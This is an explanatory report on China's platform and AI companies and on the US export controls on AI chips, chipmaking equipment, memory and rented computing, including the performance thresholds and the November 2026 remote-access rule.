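# China's digital economy and the US-China technology dispute: what trade restrictions do to AI and semiconductor competition

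## How China's platform and AI companies grew, and what they buy abroad

In the US-China technology dispute, the two governments have since 2018 restricted trade and investment in chips, machinery, software and minerals. The United States has used tariffs (taxes on imports, paid by the importer), bans on investment, and export controls, which ban the sale of an item or require a license for it, depending on its destination, buyer or purpose. China has replied with tariffs and with export controls, mainly on minerals that makers of chips, magnets and weapons need. A truce suspends some of these measures until 10 January 2027.

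The dispute affects artificial intelligence most, because China's AI companies grew by using processors that American firms design and a Taiwanese firm makes. American officials have argued that withholding those processors slows Chinese AI. Critics, including the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, reply that it only speeds up the growth of a Chinese rival. Judging these claims requires knowing where China's AI companies came from, what funds them, and where they depend on foreign suppliers.

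### Two counts of the digital economy

The digital economy includes the production of digital goods and services, and other production that relies on them. Official Chinese figures for its size range from a tenth of GDP to more than two fifths, depending on how much of that other production statisticians include.

The narrow count covers "core industries", which include electronics factories, telecoms, software, internet services and other businesses that could not operate without digital technology and data. Their value added was 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). The share for 2023 was 9.9%, according to the bureau's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of Digital Economy* (2025). Factories making digital products contributed about a third of the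 2024 total. "Digital factor-driven industries", the category that includes online marketplaces, contributed less than a fifth, or about 2% of GDP.

The broad count also includes the output in every other industry that statisticians attribute to digital technology. If a steel mill installs sensors and scheduling software, for example, the estimated gain in output and efficiency goes into the total. The best-known broad count comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Its latest yearly report, *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), gives a total of 59.2 trillion yuan for 2024, or 43.8% of GDP. An earlier edition, *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2023年)* (2023), attributes 41 trillion of the 50.2 trillion yuan total for 2022 to traditional industries' use of digital technology.

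| Count | Year | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core industries, National Bureau of Statistics of China | 2024 | 14.1 | 10.5% |
| Broad, CAICT | 2024 | 59.2 | 43.8% |

Two other broad estimates for 2025 show how uncertain the larger number is. The National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, puts the digital economy at 49 trillion yuan, about 35% of GDP (Li, 2026, *China's digital push accelerates*). A study by the PHBS Think Tank (2026), at Peking University's business school in Shenzhen, puts it at only 24.5%. The National Data Administration's figure is also lower than the 50.2 trillion yuan, or 41.5% of GDP, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced for 2022 (Xinhua, 2023, *China's digital economy a new growth engine to drive modernization*). The two official figures would mean the digital economy shrank over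 three years in which every agency reported growth, so a change of method is the more likely explanation. CAICT labels its own figures academic research, not official statistics.

These estimates differ little on the size of the digital industries themselves, which the think tank puts at 15.9 trillion yuan and the National Data Administration at 14.7 trillion. Nearly all the difference between the totals comes from how much output from digitised traditional industries, such as steel, is included. The narrow count, which covers only the digital industries, is more useful for studying a chip dispute because chip restrictions affect steel mills only indirectly.

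### From marketplaces to recommendation

The best-known firms in the core industries are platform companies, whose main service connects users, sellers or advertisers. Jack Ma founded Alibaba in Hangzhou in 1999, and in 2003 it opened Taobao, a marketplace for small merchants. Few Chinese shoppers then had credit cards or trusted a stranger to send the goods. Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, dealt with both problems by holding the buyer's money until the parcel arrived. It grew into a general mobile wallet and then a separate finance company, Ant Group.

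Tencent, founded in Shenzhen in 1998, built its payment business on its existing chat users. It had attracted them first with the QQ messenger and from 2011 with WeChat, to which it added a wallet. A street stall with a printed QR code could take money from either company's customers, and much of urban China switched from cash to phone payments without first adopting cards. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) gives 1.45 billion monthly users for WeChat and its mainland version.

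Baidu built its business on search advertising from 2000. Meituan started in 2010 with group discounts and moved into food delivery, where software matches orders to couriers minute by minute. Pinduoduo started in 2015 and sold cheap goods to shoppers who recruited friends to buy with them, often over WeChat. It later launched Temu to sell low-priced goods abroad.

ByteDance, founded in 2012, built its news application Toutiao and its video applications Douyin and TikTok around a recommendation system rather than users' friends or searches. The system estimates how likely a user is to finish, like or share each video, and ranks the videos by a weighted sum of those probabilities. It then records what the user does and corrects its estimates. Huxiu's commentary *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026) ("ByteDance is already the largest internet company") describes the firm's real business as allocating attention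 by algorithm, with short video as only one outlet for it.

That business has grown faster than the older ones. ByteDance doesn't publish its accounts, but Huang, in *TikTok parent’s revenue grows as AI spending pressures profits*, cites people familiar with them who put its revenue at $200 billion in 2025 and $120 billion in the first half of 2026, up more than 30% from a year earlier. Alibaba's revenue in the September quarter of 2026 was about $40 billion, up 10% (Alibaba, 2026). Huxiu puts growth at Pinduoduo and Meituan near 10% as well.

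### The regulatory campaign of 2020–2022

For about two years, China's own government held these companies back more than anything else did. In a speech in Shanghai in October 2020, Jack Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. Ant was days away from selling about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest listing in history. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November.

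In April 2021 the antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for pressing merchants to sell only on its sites. Six months later it fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct. The Cyberspace Administration started investigating the ride-hailing firm Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, and eventually fined it 8 billion yuan. Tencent had to limit under-18s to three hours of online games a week, and for about nine months the authorities licensed no new games.

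Officials signalled a retreat in April 2022, as the economy weakened, and that December the leadership promised to support platform companies. The main case ended in July 2023 with a 7.1 billion yuan fine on Ant. In February 2025 Xi Jinping received Jack Ma and other founders in Beijing, which investors took as a pardon.

By mid-March 2022, Alibaba's New York shares had fallen about three quarters from their October 2020 peak. The first broad US controls on AI chips came only in October 2022. Some of the fall was due to a US law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, and lockdowns and a property slump were also weighing on the whole Chinese economy. But a study that attributes the difference in Chinese technology investment between 2019 and 2023 to export controls wrongly includes the effects of Beijing's regulatory campaign.

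### How the platforms gave rise to AI

The platforms had used machine learning at scale for years before chatbots appeared. They used it for recommendation, advertising, fraud detection and courier dispatch, which all rely on predicting what people will do from their past behavior. Each needs engineers who can train models and keep them running for hundreds of millions of users. Baidu opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and hired Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, in 2014.

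China's platform companies drew on their cloud businesses for the computing capacity that AI needs. Alibaba had to build data centres for its shopping festivals, when orders multiply for a day, and from 2009 it developed a business renting computing capacity to others. A cloud company is well placed to develop AI because it can spread the cost of chips over its own models and its customers' work. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* puts Alibaba's quarterly revenue from AI cloud and computing services at 61 billion yuan, up 53% in a year. Tencent's cloud growth quickened partly because the company assigned more of its computing capacity to outside customers, according to its third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). This suggests that customers wanted more computing capacity than Tencent's chips could provide.

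Shopping and advertising have so far financed the platforms' AI businesses. Alibaba (2025) said it was reinvesting its profits and free cash flow, and had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters. ByteDance earns about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese firm has disclosed, according to *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is 2% of its $200 billion revenue in 2025.

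User data is a doubtful advantage for platforms building large language models. Records of clicks and purchases are excellent material for recommendation systems, but a large language model learns mostly from text, much of it on the public web, where start-ups can collect it too. Platforms have a clearer advantage in distribution, because they can put new products in front of their users. Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, said ByteDance had used its skill at distributing content to distribute AI products, according to *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

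ByteDance's main AI products are the chatbot Doubao and the video generator Seedance. Alibaba develops the Qwen family, largely as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba released more than 100 such models in 2024 from one generation, Qwen 2.5. Tencent develops the Hy models, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, publishes open-weight models under the name MiMo.

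Though independent, the start-ups rely on investment from the platforms. Moonshot, founded in Beijing in 2023 and known for its Kimi models, sold a stake of about a third to Alibaba within a year. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu, took money from Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. DeepSeek is the exception. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that used machine learning to trade and had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the US export controls of October 2022. Its success without shoppers, advertisers or cloud customers is the best reason to doubt that a platform's data were ever essential in the way that engineers, money and chips were.

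### The plans behind them

Made in China 2025, a state industrial plan issued in 2015, named ten sectors for upgrading, the first of which was information technology, including chips. It set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. The target alarmed US officials, who relied heavily on the plan in their 2018 case for tariffs. Internet Plus, another state strategy from 2015, encouraged older industries to adopt online services.

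The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The science ministry then assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent, each of which was already strong in its field. Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026) puts the core AI industry above 1.2 trillion yuan, so by the government's count it passed the 2030 size target about five years early. That figure does not measure how much the industry depends on imported parts.

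The current programme, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its guidelines in August 2025, aiming for AI devices and agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *China's digital economy to exceed 10% of GDP by year-end* (Fan, 2025) reports that the programme is also one of the eight areas of the government's "Digital China" action plan. Jin and colleagues add that the guidelines call for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and that the Five-Year Plans had already made technological self-reliance a national priority. China therefore wanted to do without foreign suppliers before the chip controls, though the controls may have strengthened that wish.

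### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and using the model means multiplying them by other numbers. Most of these multiplications are independent, so a machine can do them at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores that run varied instructions quickly, while an AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation at once. Nvidia's chips began as graphics processors, which use the same kind of arithmetic to colour the pixels on a screen.

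Training is the process that sets the parameters. The model guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, software measures the error, and every parameter involved shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. By a common rule of thumb this takes six operations per parameter per token: two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. DeepSeek's V3, a model of December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

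6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek reported training its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under two months. The chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model during training, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip.

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, needs only the prediction step, at two operations per parameter per token, but it continues for as long as people use the model. The chip must also fetch the parameters from memory repeatedly as the answer grows, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. Tencent says users of just one of its products, the AI agent WorkBuddy, consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day. On a model of V3's size, that would take over 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, more than twice the total for V3's training run. The true figure is lower,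 because agents reread the same text many times and the system stores much of that work instead of repeating it. Still, a chip shortage constrains a popular service at least as much as it constrains a laboratory.

### Who supplies what

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Specialized companies handle different stages of production, and at several stages two or three companies hold most of the market.

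| Step | What happens | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese firms at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers decide what the circuits do | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head |
| Design software | Programs arrange and test billions of transistors | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Empyrean |
| Lithography | Light prints the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon, Canon (Japan) | SMEE |
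| Other chipmaking tools | Machines deposit, etch and inspect each layer | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
| Fabrication | A factory repeats these steps over many weeks | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory feeds the processor data fast enough | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
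| Packaging | Processor and memory go onto one base | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET |

Lithography, the use of light to print circuits, is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer detail. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and print lines down to about 38 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML sells, use light of 13.5 nanometres and print lines down to about 13. A factory with deep-ultraviolet machines can still make finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and spoils more chips. Names such as "7-nanometre" refer to a process node, or generation of manufacturing, and no longer measure any one part of the chip.

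American companies fabricate few of the world's most advanced chips, but they are strong in chip design software and in tools that factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China use. This gives the US government leverage over goods that never enter the United States.

### What China bought before the controls

China's customs recorded about $430 billion of chip imports in 2021, more than the country spent on crude oil. Much of that went into phones and laptops that Chinese factories then exported, so the total overstates China's own consumption. China was also the world's largest market for chipmaking machinery, but it could not buy the most advanced machines. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, ordered an extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2018, and the Dutch government withheld the export licence.

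Chinese companies depended almost entirely on Nvidia for advanced AI chips. Nvidia held about 95% of China's market for them before the American curbs tightened, according to a Reuters report that Khaleej Times ran as *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The companies that Washington has since cleared to buy Nvidia's H200 chip include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, so the platforms are still the main customers. They also relied on Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, which had been the standard tool of AI engineers for a decade. A company that switches to another maker's chips therefore has to rewrite and retest a good deal of software.

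China's AI companies depended on Nvidia more than Nvidia depended on them. China once accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Khaleej Times, a share that a fast-growing company can replace with other buyers. China's AI companies had no other supplier at that scale.

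## How the export controls on chips, equipment and rented computing work

The US government uses that dependence through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Most American goods can go to most countries without a licence. BIS may require one because of what the item is, who is buying it, what the buyer will use it for, who is helping the buyer, or how a foreign factory made it. One shipment can fall under several of these controls.

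| Ground for control | What needs a licence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A listed product going to certain countries | Nvidia's H100 chip going to China, since 2022 |
| Buyer | Nearly anything under US jurisdiction going to a named organisation | Sales to Huawei, since 2019 |
| End use | An otherwise unrestricted item, if the seller knows of a restricted use | Spare parts for a Chinese factory that makes 14-nanometre chips, since 2022 |
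| Person helping | Work by US citizens, residents and companies, even with no American goods | An American engineer servicing machines in that factory, since 2022 |
| Foreign production | Goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology or equipment | Chips that TSMC makes for Huawei, since 2020 |

Exports that require a licence can still be approved. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications, from a "presumption of approval" through case-by-case review to a "presumption of denial", which usually means refusal. It can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled items. Under the rules, a seller who ignores warning signs also counts as someone who "knows".

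### ZTE, Huawei and SMIC

ZTE, a Shenzhen maker of telecoms equipment and phones, pleaded guilty in 2017 to sending American equipment to Iran. BIS suspended a seven-year ban on sales to the company on condition that it kept to a settlement. In April 2018 BIS imposed the ban after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and had paid them full bonuses. ZTE depended on Qualcomm's phone chips, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. After President Trump intervened, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board, and BIS lifted the ban in July.

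The ban on ZTE was a denial order, which punishes a past offence. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations that can receive US items only under licence. Officials from several departments can add any organisation that they consider a risk to national security or foreign policy, even if it has no conviction.

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers then needed a licence for American items, and for foreign items if controlled American content made up more than 25% of their value. Huawei could still get chips that its subsidiary HiSilicon designed and TSMC made in Taiwan, because they contained too little American content to exceed that limit.

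BIS closed this route with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The rule can cover a product that contains nothing American and never passes through the United States if the factory used American design software or machines, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. In May 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips Huawei designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to any chip made with American tools if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

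BIS added the contract chipmaker SMIC to the list in December 2020 on milder terms. It set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Few machines fit that description, because the same etching and deposition tools can work on both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre production lines, so SMIC could keep buying most of what it needed.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended 50% rule

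Entity List restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company unless BIS had named it too. By August 2020, BIS had individually named about 150 Huawei affiliates. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties.

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how the rule counts ownership. It adds listed parties' stakes together, so a company in which two of them hold 30% and 20% is covered. Coverage also passes down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the third is covered even though the listed company's economic share in it is only a quarter. Control alone doesn't count, so an affiliate in which a listed company holds 49% of the shares and appoints the whole board falls outside the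 rule, though a careful exporter would still examine it more closely.

The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, in exchange for Beijing's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The text remains in the regulations, so the rule returns when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. BIS hasn't indicated whether it would change the rule first.

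### October 2022: from companies to a country

Listing companies one at a time left every unlisted Chinese company free to buy the best chips and machines on the market. On 7 October 2022, BIS extended the restrictions to the whole country. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* traces the policy to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips.

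The new rule required a licence for AI chips above a performance limit and for computers that contained them. It also required one for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, that was meant for a Chinese supercomputer or for a factory making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips of similar sophistication. US citizens, residents and companies now needed a licence to help such a factory. Within days, American chip-equipment makers were withdrawing engineers from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of storage chips.

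The last part of the package was a new foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Without it, many of Nvidia's processors would have gone straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Chinese customers. Because TSMC uses American tools, the rule allowed BIS to require a licence for these shipments.

According to Mondaq, these controls were unilateral and applied mostly to commercial goods, several steps removed from anything resembling a weapon. The lack of partners weakened the controls in practice, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could keep selling machines that contained little American technology until their own governments acted in 2023.

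### Measuring a chip: the H100 and the H800

A control on chips needs a way to compare them. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip could perform per second at its peak. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because these are two operations. Manufacturers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so a buyer can apply the formula by multiplying the advertised figure by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number.

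Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

A chip that runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers gets the same score for both, because the score is speed multiplied by bit length. If the score counted speed alone, it would double when the chip's maker quoted the speed for less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the previous generation, just met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The H100, with links of 900, far exceeded both.

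A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia designed the H800 to exceed just one. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia cut the speed of its main links to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could sell the chip in China without a licence until October 2023.

Limiting the speed of the links between chips made some sense, because slow links delay training. But engineers can rearrange the work to send less data. DeepSeek did so when it trained V3 on H800s, and it also set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication. These changes took up engineering time and part of each chip's capacity, but the H800 was still as fast at arithmetic as the chip the US government had banned.

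### October 2023: performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The new measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equal of one restricted chip, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four separate chips. Each would score 3,958, below the old limit of 4,800, and a customer could buy four. The density of each quarter would still be the same as the whole:

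15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

A chip now needs a licence for China if it meets any row of this table.

| Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H800 meets the first row three times over. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, meets none. It runs at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a piece of silicon the size of the H100's:

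296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The total is 32 points below the limit of 2,400, and the density is just below 3.2. Nvidia reached these figures by keeping the H100's large chip but leaving most of its arithmetic capacity unused, which would make no commercial sense without the rule.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Main links, gigabytes a second | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
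|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it was poor for training but good for running finished models, where fetching parameters takes much of the time. The 2023 table has no row for memory, a gap the government closed in April 2025 by telling Nvidia in a letter that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia and AMD, which had a similar chip, wrote down billions of dollars of inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules*. In January 2026 BIS loosened the policy by opening case-by-case review to chips scoring below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200.

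Chinese companies could have bought chips through third countries, so in 2023 BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also introduced a headquarters test, under which a sale to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence because the parent company is Chinese. Later changes to the regulations left some doubt about whether this test still applied worldwide, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

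The 2023 rules brought American controls on chipmaking machines closer to the new Dutch and Japanese ones. BIS also put 13 Chinese entities on the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Once a designer is listed, a contract chipmaker abroad needs a licence to make its chips.

### December 2024: memory and foreign machines

Huawei was designing its own AI processors by 2024, but it bought the high-bandwidth memory for them abroad, mostly from South Korea. On 2 December 2024 BIS added this memory to the control list if its bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every generation then in production exceeded that limit.

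The same package also restricted machinery made outside the United States. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. One covers a selected group of advanced machines bound for anywhere in China. The other covers nearly all other listed machines, but only when bound for certain factories on the Entity List that BIS associates with advanced chips. BIS added 140 names to the list at the same time.

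Under both rules, a foreign machine comes under US control if it contains even one American chip. BIS also told sellers to presume that every machine contains one, so Mondaq reads the rules as covering virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. But BIS exempted machines from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with equivalent controls, so the rules put more pressure on toolmakers in countries such as South Korea and Singapore, which had no exemption.

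The controls also had a gap in contract chipmaking. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer was found in one of Huawei's AI processors. In response, BIS has presumed since January 2025 that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or a trusted factory confirms the chip's modest size.

In May 2025 BIS applied similar reasoning to Huawei's Ascend processors. It presumed that they were made in violation of US rules, so anyone who bought, financed or used them without authorisation would break the rules too. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes this as effectively a ban on using the chips, for non-Americans as well as Americans. BIS can hardly enforce the ban inside China, but banks and cloud companies elsewhere have reason to take it seriously.

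### The diffusion rule

By January 2025 the Biden administration thought that rules aimed at China alone left too many ways around them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. It would have let the United States' 18 closest allies buy the chips freely and barred sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes.

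More than 100 countries fell between these groups, each with a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips. A country could double its limit by signing a security agreement with the United States (Crouse, 2025, *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*). Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count toward the limit.

Supporters of such a rule argued that smugglers and shell companies can move faster than officials can list them, while limiting a country's total chip imports leaves fewer chips to divert. Nvidia objected that limiting sales to friendly countries would lead them to buy from Huawei. The Trump administration also opposed the rule, saying it was too complicated and would damage relations with those countries. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for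 another 18 months.

### Rented computing: the rule of November 2026

Dropping the country limits left Chinese companies free to rent computing power abroad. A Chinese developer that couldn't import H100s could use thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

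On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier of AI chips, or of servers that contain them, needs a licence if it knows that the hardware is going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

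The limit is low. Dividing it by the H100's score gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit allows about 750 chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H800. That is a little over a third of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, so at the same efficiency the training run would take about five months instead of just under two. A Chinese start-up could still experiment abroad without a licence, but it could hardly train a frontier model or serve a popular one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the diffusion rule let companies order more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

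Splitting the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid the rule, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work. Renting through a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid it either, because the headquarters test applies here too. The rule also covers customers with no Chinese owner if they use the computing power to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

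Suppliers such as Nvidia or a server maker must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier will be presumed to know of a restricted use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

The obligations continue after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its authorisation. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a significant scale have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The data-centre control has no exception for American operators.

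BIS also claimed that part of this had already been illegal. In its view, the 2023 headquarters test required a licence for chips going to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It invited companies that had read the old rule more narrowly to report themselves.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

A Chinese company may use more than 12 million TPP abroad without a licence if the computing power serves only "commercial recommender systems" and the supplier files a report with BIS. The definition covers systems that rank, filter or suggest products and content based on users' behaviour, but excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

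ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to rank TikTok videos for users in Indonesia, but the cluster would lose the exemption if it also ran the company's chatbot or video generator. The exemption protects the platform companies' older, advertising-funded business and leaves their generative AI subject to the controls. It may be hard to enforce because the same chips can do both kinds of work and BIS would have to rely largely on reports from the data centre.

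#### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

Separately, sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers chips in these countries especially likely to end up with restricted users, and it reviews applications case by case. US-headquartered companies are exempt if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity and TPP, according to the National Law Review (2026). Microsoft can therefore import chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, but it must obey the same limit on Chinese customers.

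The United Arab Emirates faces looser controls under a July 2026 rule. BIS approves licences for exports to the country by default, and sales that involve only pre-approved companies need no licence.

The November rule also tightened the presumption about contract chipmaking. Holland & Knight singles out Israel, whose chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

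#### Does BIS have the authority?

The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the law supports all of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but renting out remote access to a chip does not move the chip. BIS itself had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. BIS responds that it is controlling the hardware, and that putting a chip to a forbidden use counts as transferring it.

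That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips already in a foreign data centre, whose owner may have had no part in exporting them. But the operator has a reason to comply even if its lawyers think BIS would lose in court, because BIS can refuse licences for the next generation of chips. The announcement also exposed a dispute within the government, because BIS described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

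The same rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule, including its country tiers and licence exceptions. Only some parts survive, such as the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so a restricted chip stays under US control even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

### Controls on AI models

Anyone who obtains the file of a model's parameters, or weights, can run the model without repeating the training. The diffusion rule included the first US control on exporting weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek's V3 took. Open-weight models were exempt because a licence requirement can't stop people abroad from obtaining a public file.

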